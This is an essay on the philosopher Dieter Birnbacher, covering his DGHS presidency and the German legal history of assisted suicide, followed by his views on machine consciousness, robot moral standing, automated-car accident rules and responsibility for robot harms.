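Suicide is not a crime in Germany, and until 2015 it was generally legal to help a person who took the final step themselves. Killing someone at their request was a crime and still is. An early draft of a new section 217 of the Criminal Code would have punished only people who helped with suicide for profit. Opus Dei's *Dammbruch bei der Sterbehilfe* (2013) reports a talk in Munich in which the medical ethicist Axel Bauer attacked this draft as a Trojan horse. He said that hardly anyone in Germany helped for profit and feared that banning only such help would open the way to help given without profit.

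The version that parliament passed in November 2015 went much further. It made *geschäftsmäßig* assistance punishable by up to three years in prison. Lawyers apply that word to anything a person means to do repeatedly, paid or unpaid, although it sounds like "commercial". The ban therefore covered associations, and possibly a doctor who helped more than one patient. A relative who helped once remained exempt.

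Birnbacher became president of the DGHS in 2016, while the ban was in force. Humanistischer Pressedienst reports that he took part in the constitutional proceedings against it as president, but gives no details of his role. The complainants included associations, doctors and seriously ill people. Shortly before the judgment, he wrote an editorial for the DGHS's *Humanes Leben · Humanes Sterben 2020-1* (2020) about a second ban, which concerned access to a lethal drug under narcotics law. An administrative court in Cologne had referred that ban to the Constitutional Court, and he called the referral a breakthrough. He also saw a widening gap between Christian conservative politics and a society that also wanted self-determination in dying. The Constitutional Court later rejected the referral as inadmissible.

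On 26 February 2020 the court declared section 217 void. It derived a right to a self-determined death from human dignity and the general right of personality. The right includes the freedom to take one's own life and to accept help from anyone willing to give it. It does not depend on illness, and the state may not judge whether a person's reasons are good enough. The judges accepted that parliament may protect people from pressure, but found the ban disproportionate. No doctor had to help, and the professional rules in many parts of Germany forbade it, so without associations the right would have been largely unusable in practice.

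The Academy for Ethics in Medicine (AEM), a German professional society, derives two duties for the state from the court's ruling (AEM 2022). The state must prevent people from ending their lives rashly, against their will or because illness has impaired their judgement. It must also ensure that someone who is firmly resolved can count on reasonable help. The court left parliament free to require counselling or waiting periods, and made clear that nobody can be forced to assist.

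Parliament has struggled to write a law that satisfies both duties. In July 2023 it rejected two bills. One would have made organised help a crime again except after psychiatric examination and counselling, and the other would have let doctors prescribe a lethal drug after counselling. Parliament had still not replaced section 217 by the fifth anniversary of the judgment, which the DGHS's *humanes leben humanes sterben 2025-2* (2025) marked in its editorial. Organised help was legal, within the limits of the general criminal law on killing and on people who cannot decide freely.

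Birnbacher had left the presidency by then. The DGHS's *Humanes Leben · Humanes Sterben 2021-1* (2021) reports that he opened the delegates' meeting on 7 November 2020 as president, and the lawyer Robert Roßbruch signed that issue's editorial as his successor. The handover very probably took place at that meeting. Birnbacher was vice-president in 2025.

### Why he would permit assisted suicide

Birnbacher bases his case on self-determination. In his editorial for the DGHS's *humanes leben humanes sterben 2025-1* (2025), he answers authors who weigh a patient's right to decide against the doctor's duty to care for the patient's well-being. He agrees that the two can conflict, but he gives the right to decide priority in ethics as well as in law. In his view, doctors may not treat people of sound judgement against their will merely because they might be glad of it later. He accepts, however,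 that the person must be able to judge the situation, and that the wish to die must have lasted for some time and not simply express an acute crisis.

His work on acts and omissions supports the same view. A patient may refuse a ventilator and die. If letting someone die is no better in itself than causing death, helping with a suicide cannot be wrong just because it is an act. An opponent can accept this and still object to the side effects, such as pressure on other patients.

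It is less obvious that a utilitarian may rank self-determination above well-being. Suppose someone's wish to die would pass within a year and many good years would follow. Birnbacher rejects discounting future well-being, so for him those years should weigh heavily, and they would belong to the same person who wants to die now. A utilitarian can reply that people usually know better than their doctors what their lives are worth to them, and that nobody could feel secure if doctors could overrule them. This is a good argument for a firm rule, but it is weaker where doctors have strong grounds to expect the wish to pass. The condition that the wish must last removes part of the difficulty.

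Bauer was mainly concerned about mentally ill people, who he said need help and not a ticket to death. Birnbacher's conditions exclude many of these people, but only if someone recognises them. That can be difficult, because a depression may last for months and leave a person perfectly able to argue. The DGHS relies on a "double four-eyes principle" ("four eyes" is the usual German term for a check by two people). Roßbruch said at a press conference that the principle had worked well (DGHS, 2024), but he was judging his own association's cases.

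Bauer also spoke of a dam breaking, but the numbers so far are small. The DGHS arranged 229 assisted suicides in 2022, while about 10,000 people a year take their own lives in Germany. The DGHS is not the only association that offers such help, and the low total doesn't show that each of the 229 people decided freely. But it does count against the prediction of a sudden, large increase.

In a talk published as a transcript, the commissioner for disabled people in the state of Bremen raised a different worry, that disabled, old or dependent people may have to live in conditions that deny them dignity (Behindertenbeauftragter Bremen, 2024). Someone in a bad nursing home may want to die for years, with a clear head, but would want to live if the care were better. Birnbacher's conditions would not rule out helping this person die. He could say that refusing help would leave the person in the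 same home with one choice fewer. That is a fair answer as far as the individual is concerned, but it does not excuse the state for conditions in the home. Some theologians have also approached the question by looking at care. *Sterbehilfe*, a DGHS booklet by Schneider, Kreß and colleagues (2015), examined the planned law from a religious point of view. The Catholic moral theologian Eberhard Schockenhoff devoted his chapter to dying people's claim to palliative care, and Birnbacher wrote the closing reflection.

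### Adviser and campaigner

The booklet came out in October 2015, a month before parliament voted on section 217. Birnbacher was then in the middle of his term as chair of ZEKO. He gave up the chair in September 2016 and probably became president of the DGHS shortly afterwards, since the DGHS traditionally holds its delegates' meeting around 7 November. But he remained an ordinary member of ZEKO in the term that began that November. A biography from the BBVA Foundation lists both positions.

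There is a good case for letting Birnbacher serve on ZEKO while he held office at the DGHS. ZEKO has never looked for members without convictions, and its theologians have commitments of their own. He was one of up to 16 members, his DGHS office was public, and readers could check the reasons in any opinion he signed. He was hardly following the medical establishment either, because the German Medical Association's model code barred doctors from assisting in suicides until 2021. Taupitz's overview of the 26 opinions ZEKO had published by October 2021 includes none on assisted suicide.

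On the other hand, a campaign president, unlike a philosopher, has a duty to represent his members' position even when he doubts it, whereas a member of an ethics commission should be free to change his mind in the meeting. Under ZEKO's statute, the bodies that propose members are not to put forward their own representatives, presumably for this reason. Some of the commission's subjects were also close to the DGHS's interests. One old cause of the DGHS is advance directives, the documents in which people refuse or request treatment for a time when they can no longer speak for themselves. The commission and the German Medical Association published joint advice on them in 2018, and the Zentrale Ethikkommission (2019) followed with an opinion on planning such decisions in advance. In the DGHS's *Humanes Leben · Humanes Sterben 2020-4* (2020), Birnbacher gave a mixed assessment of the association's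 first 40 years and recalled that advance directives had been in the Civil Code since 2009.

ZEKO introduced a formal procedure for declaring conflicts of interest only in its ninth term, after he had left, though it would have suited his situation well. An ordinary member need only declare an interest openly when the subject is doping or the age of refugees. But if ZEKO had taken up assisted suicide while he was president of the DGHS, he would have had to leave the drafting and the vote to others, although the commission could still have invited him to give evidence.

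## How did he come to robots, and what does he say about them?

Birnbacher wrote about conscious machines long before he became president of the DGHS. His paper "Artificial Consciousness" appeared in 1995 in the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger's collection *Conscious Experience*. The subject was close to his early book on Wittgenstein's criteria, because if a groan does not prove that a person is in pain, it is even weaker evidence of pain in a machine. He later returned to machines by way of animal ethics, which deals with beings that cannot say how they feel. In 2017 he spoke to a government commission on automated driving.

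### Thinking without feeling

On his philosophy blog, Murphy quotes the 1995 paper's distinction between states of consciousness and mental acts. Someone who is in pain, comfortable or depressed must be experiencing something. Birnbacher doubts that the same is true of someone who calculates, perceives or understands, because these words have two senses: a "consciousness-sense", which applies only to beings capable of consciousness, and an "achievement-sense", which applies to anything that performs the task. A player can say that the chess computer means this pawn and not the one in front of the king, and the sentence can be literally true even if the computer experiences nothing.

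Murphy objects that such sentences are literally true only for someone who has already accepted Birnbacher's definitions. The objection has some merit, since many people would say that a computer only behaves as if it understood. But Birnbacher did not invent the looser usage. People talk this way about chess programs and scanners all the time and rarely feel that they are using a metaphor.

Birnbacher treats feeling differently from thinking. For him, an emotion involves a judgement, a state of excitement and a desire or aversion, but also a felt quality, with its own intensity and depth, which he calls "irreducibly subjective". A robot vacuum cleaner might register the stairs as a danger, speed up its motors and back away, but it would not be afraid unless it felt something. Since his ethics ties value to conscious satisfaction, nothing can be good or bad for a machine that thinks only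 in the achievement-sense.

He is strict about what would show that a machine feels. In the passages that Murphy quotes, he calls it unreasonable to ascribe pain to a machine merely because it reacts to damage with pain behaviour. He also denies that producing sentences with "I" in them is enough for a machine to be treated as a self-conscious being. The philosopher Michael Scriven had proposed testing a robot by asking it questions about its conscious life, and Birnbacher considers this test "fundamentally mistaken". Chatbots have since illustrated the difficulty, because they learn from huge amounts of text in which people describe their feelings and can therefore answer Scriven's questions fluently whether or not they feel anything.

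Behaviour can also hide pain. The American philosopher Bernard Rollin pointed out that cows often eat right after an operation. Birnbacher thinks they may still be in pain, since a cow that stopped grazing would soon weaken and stand out to predators. He thinks an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, is a better guide than behaviour. Here he disagrees with Wittgenstein, who, on Birnbacher's reading, treated behaviour as the criterion of an inner state and its causes in the brain only as symptoms.

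A machine has no EEG, so someone would have to work out what corresponds to one. Birnbacher also grants that a world of "imitation men", who behave just like people but feel nothing, is logically possible. They could have thoughts and expectations in the achievement-sense. If such beings are possible, no outward performance can strictly prove that a machine is conscious, though it might make consciousness more or less likely.

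### Robots and animals

The slides for Birnbacher's talk *Ethik und Robotik* ("Ethics and Robotics") are on the Würzburg law faculty's website. He probably gave the talk in 2010 or later, because he quotes a passage on great apes from the EU's 2010 directive on animal experiments.

He thinks many questions about robots are familiar from other machines. To judge whether it is right to make, sell, use and dispose of a robot, people will want to know whether it is safe and stays under control, which human skills it makes obsolete, and whether it opens the way to something worse. They may also consider whether the public accepts it and what it symbolises. The unfamiliar questions concern cyborgs (hybrids of human and machine), robots that can feel, and autonomous robots.

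Birnbacher draws on animal ethics to discuss robots. Many of the animals people want to protect are also bred for human use. Animals act partly on their own, and like robots they can be damaged, endanger others and last only a limited time. He thinks robots could conceivably reproduce, and that their "artificial" evolution might continue until they become conscious. Animals and robots already overlap in cases such as RoboRoach, a cockroach with electronics attached, which he places in Tokyo in 1996.

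The comparison between animals and machines is older than robotics. Sombetzki, who also sees robot ethics as related to animal ethics, cites the philosopher David Gunkel's observation that Descartes put animals and machines on the same footing. Most readers take Descartes to have denied that animals feel, so for him the comparison lowered the moral standing of animals. Birnbacher uses it to ask when a machine would have to be given the same moral standing as an animal.

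Birnbacher thinks we should regard cyborgs as human beings, with full human moral rights, if only to minimise the risk of error. If people wrongly treat a person as a machine, they may dismantle someone, which is worse than losing some money and convenience by treating a machine as a person. This argument is convincing for a patient whose brain depends partly on implants. It is less convincing for a machine with a few human nerve cells in it, particularly if a hospital had to choose between saving the machine and saving an ordinary patient, because wrongly treating the machine as a person could then lead to the patient's death.

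Whether anyone should create hybrids is a separate matter. Birnbacher finds the reasons for rejecting human-animal hybrids unclear. Opponents may want to spare the hybrid a miserable life, as people do when they ban the breeding of animals that are bound to suffer. Or they may dislike the confusion of species, as some people dislike how reproductive medicine can confuse family relationships. The first reason applies only where the hybrid would suffer.

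According to Birnbacher, people have direct duties to a robot, owed for its own sake, if it is conscious and can have interests in a weak sense, an idea he takes from the German philosopher Leonard Nelson. In this sense, a dog with a thorn in its paw has an interest in being rid of the pain, although it has never thought that it wants this. A robot that can feel would be in the same position as an animal, and would not need language or a concept of itself to have such interests.

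He asks whether it matters for rights that an animal is alive and a robot is not. But his conditions for direct duties do not include being alive, which is consistent with his refusal in *Natürlichkeit* to rank natural things above artificial ones just because they are natural.

Animal ethicists mostly demand negative rights, which oblige people not to do something. Birnbacher lists rights not to suffer, not to be injured, not to be killed and not to be used up entirely as a means. Rights to active help are much narrower and mainly protect animals in human care. German law, for example, requires anyone who keeps an animal to feed, look after and house it suitably. The owner of a sentient robot would therefore owe it more than a stranger would. However, some of these rights are hard to apply to robots. A right to life means something different for a machine that its owner can switch off and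 on again, or restore from a copy.

### Would a robot feel what people feel?

Birnbacher accepts that nobody can remove the uncertainty about a robot's experiences for now, and he considers this uncertainty morally relevant. He also argues by induction, reasoning from known cases to new ones. If a robot had functional mechanisms corresponding to those of human beings, he thinks it would be hard to reconcile with inductive logic to assume that its experiences were different from ours, or even reversed.

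Suppose a robot burns its hand on a stove, pulls it back, protects it for a while and avoids the stove the next day. Suppose also that its internal processes are organised like a person's. It would be strange to think that the robot enjoyed the burn, because we have no better grounds than this behaviour and organisation for believing that a burn hurts other people.

But this argument is about what a conscious robot feels. Someone who takes imitation men seriously can accept the argument and still think that the robot feels nothing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also separates the question of whether AI systems are conscious from the question of whether, if they are, they have human-like emotions.

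We can extend the induction. The human beings we know are conscious when such mechanisms are at work in them, so a robot with the same mechanisms is probably conscious too. But every being we know to be conscious is also alive, so we cannot tell from the evidence whether the organisation of the processes is enough for consciousness, or whether it matters that they take place in a living body.

Recent work on AI consciousness divides on this point. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew up a list of indicators from scientific theories of consciousness, on the working assumption that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. One of these theories holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. The group found no strong candidate for consciousness among the AI systems of the time, but no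 obvious technical barrier to building one. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in 2025 that consciousness probably depends on being alive, and that computation alone is unlikely to produce it.

Birnbacher's argument therefore depends heavily on what counts as "corresponding". A program can correspond to a brain in how it distributes information, as that theory describes, but it has no hormones, metabolism or body to keep alive. A close copy of a brain would have a strong claim under his argument. Language models have a much weaker one, because they resemble people far more in what they write than in how they produce it.

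Comparisons with animals may help more here than comparisons with people. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science likens the problem to the question of consciousness in distantly related animals such as insects, and recommends an essay in which Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch argue that we should understand sentience in animals first. Birnbacher had also started with animals. But insects are alive and share ancestors with us, so research on them cannot by itself settle whether life is necessary for consciousness.

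### Cars that cannot avoid a crash

Automated cars raise urgent questions even if they feel nothing. In September 2016, an ethics commission of the German transport ministry, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, began work on these questions. According to its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the commission heard Birnbacher and other outside experts in January 2017. He and Peter Dabrock, the chair of the German Ethics Council, spoke about ethical issues that new technologies had raised in other fields. The philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin spoke about dilemmas on the road.

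The commission published 20 rules that June. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition in unavoidable accidents, and any offsetting of victims against one another. The German text, the Ethik-Kommission's *Automatisiertes und Vernetztes Fahren* (2017), uses *Aufrechnung* for "offsetting", the legal term for setting one debt against another. Under the same rule, however, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who do not.

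The ban on offsetting and the permission to reduce injuries seem to conflict. The Ethics Commission reconciles them by considering the risks at the time of programming, when nobody knows who the victims will be. It compares such programming with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers everyone's risk beforehand. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people ride in cars and walk as often as one another, and a program reduces the yearly deaths among them from three to one. Each person's yearly risk falls from 3 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, so all of them, including the person the program later kills, have a reason to agree to it.

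The argument works only if the program lowers the risk equally for everyone. Suppose instead that 500 people always ride and 500 always walk, and that the cars save three riders by swerving into one pedestrian. The riders' risk falls from 6 in 1,000 to zero, while the pedestrians' risk rises from zero to 2 in 1,000. Two fewer people still die, but the pedestrians have no reason to agree, and the ban on sacrificing uninvolved people protects them.

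The commission refused to conclude from its argument that a car may kill one person to save several. It followed the Constitutional Court, which in 2006 rejected sacrificing innocent people to save others, although it conceded that this position is disputed. It was less sure about accidents in which several people are already in immediate danger. There it seemed reasonable to choose the course that would kill the fewest people, but the members could not agree on every point and recommended further study.

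In a footnote on these questions, the Ethics Commission refers to "Automatisiertes Fahren" ("Automated Driving"), an article that Dieter and Wolfgang Birnbacher published in the magazine *Information Philosophie* in December 2016. The reference does not mean that the commission adopted their position or that the Birnbachers agreed with the rule.

Birnbacher's denial that acts are worse in themselves than omissions bears on the problem. Many people think a driver who stays in lane and hits three people is less guilty than one who swerves and kills one other person, because the first driver only let something happen. That distinction is hard to draw for a programmed car, because the software controls the steering whether or not the car swerves, and its makers have decided both cases in advance. A utilitarian could still support a strict rule because a looser one would cause fear. Birnbacher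 also accepts human rights as a limit on climate policy, so his utilitarianism alone does not show that he would reject the rule.

According to a commentary from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, the last part of the rule is unclear. If passengers count as people who help create the risk, a car may have to put bystanders first, and few customers will buy a car that could kill them to save a pedestrian. The Ethics Commission partly answers this by saying that nobody has a duty to sacrifice their own life, and that protecting oneself does not automatically rank below protecting others.

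That still doesn't settle the commission's own example, in which a car on a mountain road comes upon children playing and can either hit them or drive over the cliff with its passenger. The commission objects to letting a programmer decide this in advance. But the car will be running some program when it reaches the children, and if that program simply makes it brake and stay on the road, the programmer has still made the decision in advance.

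The rules also say that a car must accept harm to animals or property to prevent injury to people. If no person is at risk, the Ethics Commission wants the car to spare highly developed animals before ordinary property, because these animals can feel. Under Birnbacher's conditions, a delivery robot on the road would rank with property until there was reason to think it could feel.

The German government responded quickly to the report, sending parliament a plan of measures in August 2017 (Bundesregierung, 2017). The report also became a basis for Germany's 2021 draft law on autonomous driving.

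### Who answers for a robot's mistake?

The Ethics Commission says that when a car drives itself, responsibility shifts from the driver to manufacturers, operators and the authorities that decide on roads and laws. Ordinary product liability applies, and manufacturers must keep monitoring and improving systems they have already sold. Some theorists want to hold the machine responsible in a limited way, as a "quasi-person". Birnbacher suspects that this is really a technical proposal about where sanctions and corrections work best. He doubts that "quasi-responsibility" makes it easier to decide who answers for a failure.

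Suppose a care robot lifts a patient out of bed too fast, breaks her hip, and then plays a spoken apology. The hospital would first have to ask familiar questions, such as whether anyone had tested the lifting arm, whether a nurse could have stopped it, and whether the staff still knew how to lift a patient by hand. The apology would not be evidence of remorse. If the robot had nothing like the mechanisms behind human pain or distress, the manufacturer could scrap it without wronging it.

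If it did have such mechanisms, engineers would owe it some consideration and should not, for instance, hurt it as a punishment. But it would not be to blame for the hip just because it had them. Likewise, Birnbacher says that animals are in general not subjects of morality, even though people have duties to them.

Technicians might prevent the next accident by changing the robot's software, and in that sense the robot is the right place for a correction. But the patient wants to know who will pay for her treatment and who should have foreseen the danger, and calling the robot quasi-responsible answers neither question. A defender of the idea could reply that a robot that learns may do something nobody could have foreseen, so that no human deserves the blame, but even then the new category would only name the gap in responsibility.

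Product liability also leaves a gap. The Ethics Commission compares automated cars with airbags. If an airbag goes off when it shouldn't and kills someone, the death remains a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything one could reasonably expect. On the same principle, the patient might receive no compensation.

The robot could also do harm by working as intended. The commission considers care robots that force patients to take their medicine, supposedly for their own good, and rejects them because patients must be free to refuse. Birnbacher takes the same view of doctors. A hospital that programmed a robot to use force would be responsible for the harm even if the robot never made a mistake.

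A legislator might deal with the missing compensation by giving the robot legal rights, such as the right to own an insurance fund. Birnbacher thinks the conditions for legal rights are looser than for moral rights, because legal rights mainly serve a function. Companies can own property and sue even though they feel nothing. Since the 1960s, lawyers such as Clarence Morris and Christopher Stone in the United States have called for animals or other parts of nature to have standing in court.

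German judges were unwilling to go so far in 1988, when environmental groups sued in Hamburg in the name of the North Sea seals. The court held that German law protects animals for their own sake, but does so by imposing duties on humans, not by giving animals rights. The law can therefore recognise a direct duty to a being that has no rights. It also gives rights to companies, although nobody owes a company anything for its own sake. A care robot could own an insurance fund on the same terms as a company, but its manufacturer or the hospital would still have to pay into the fund.
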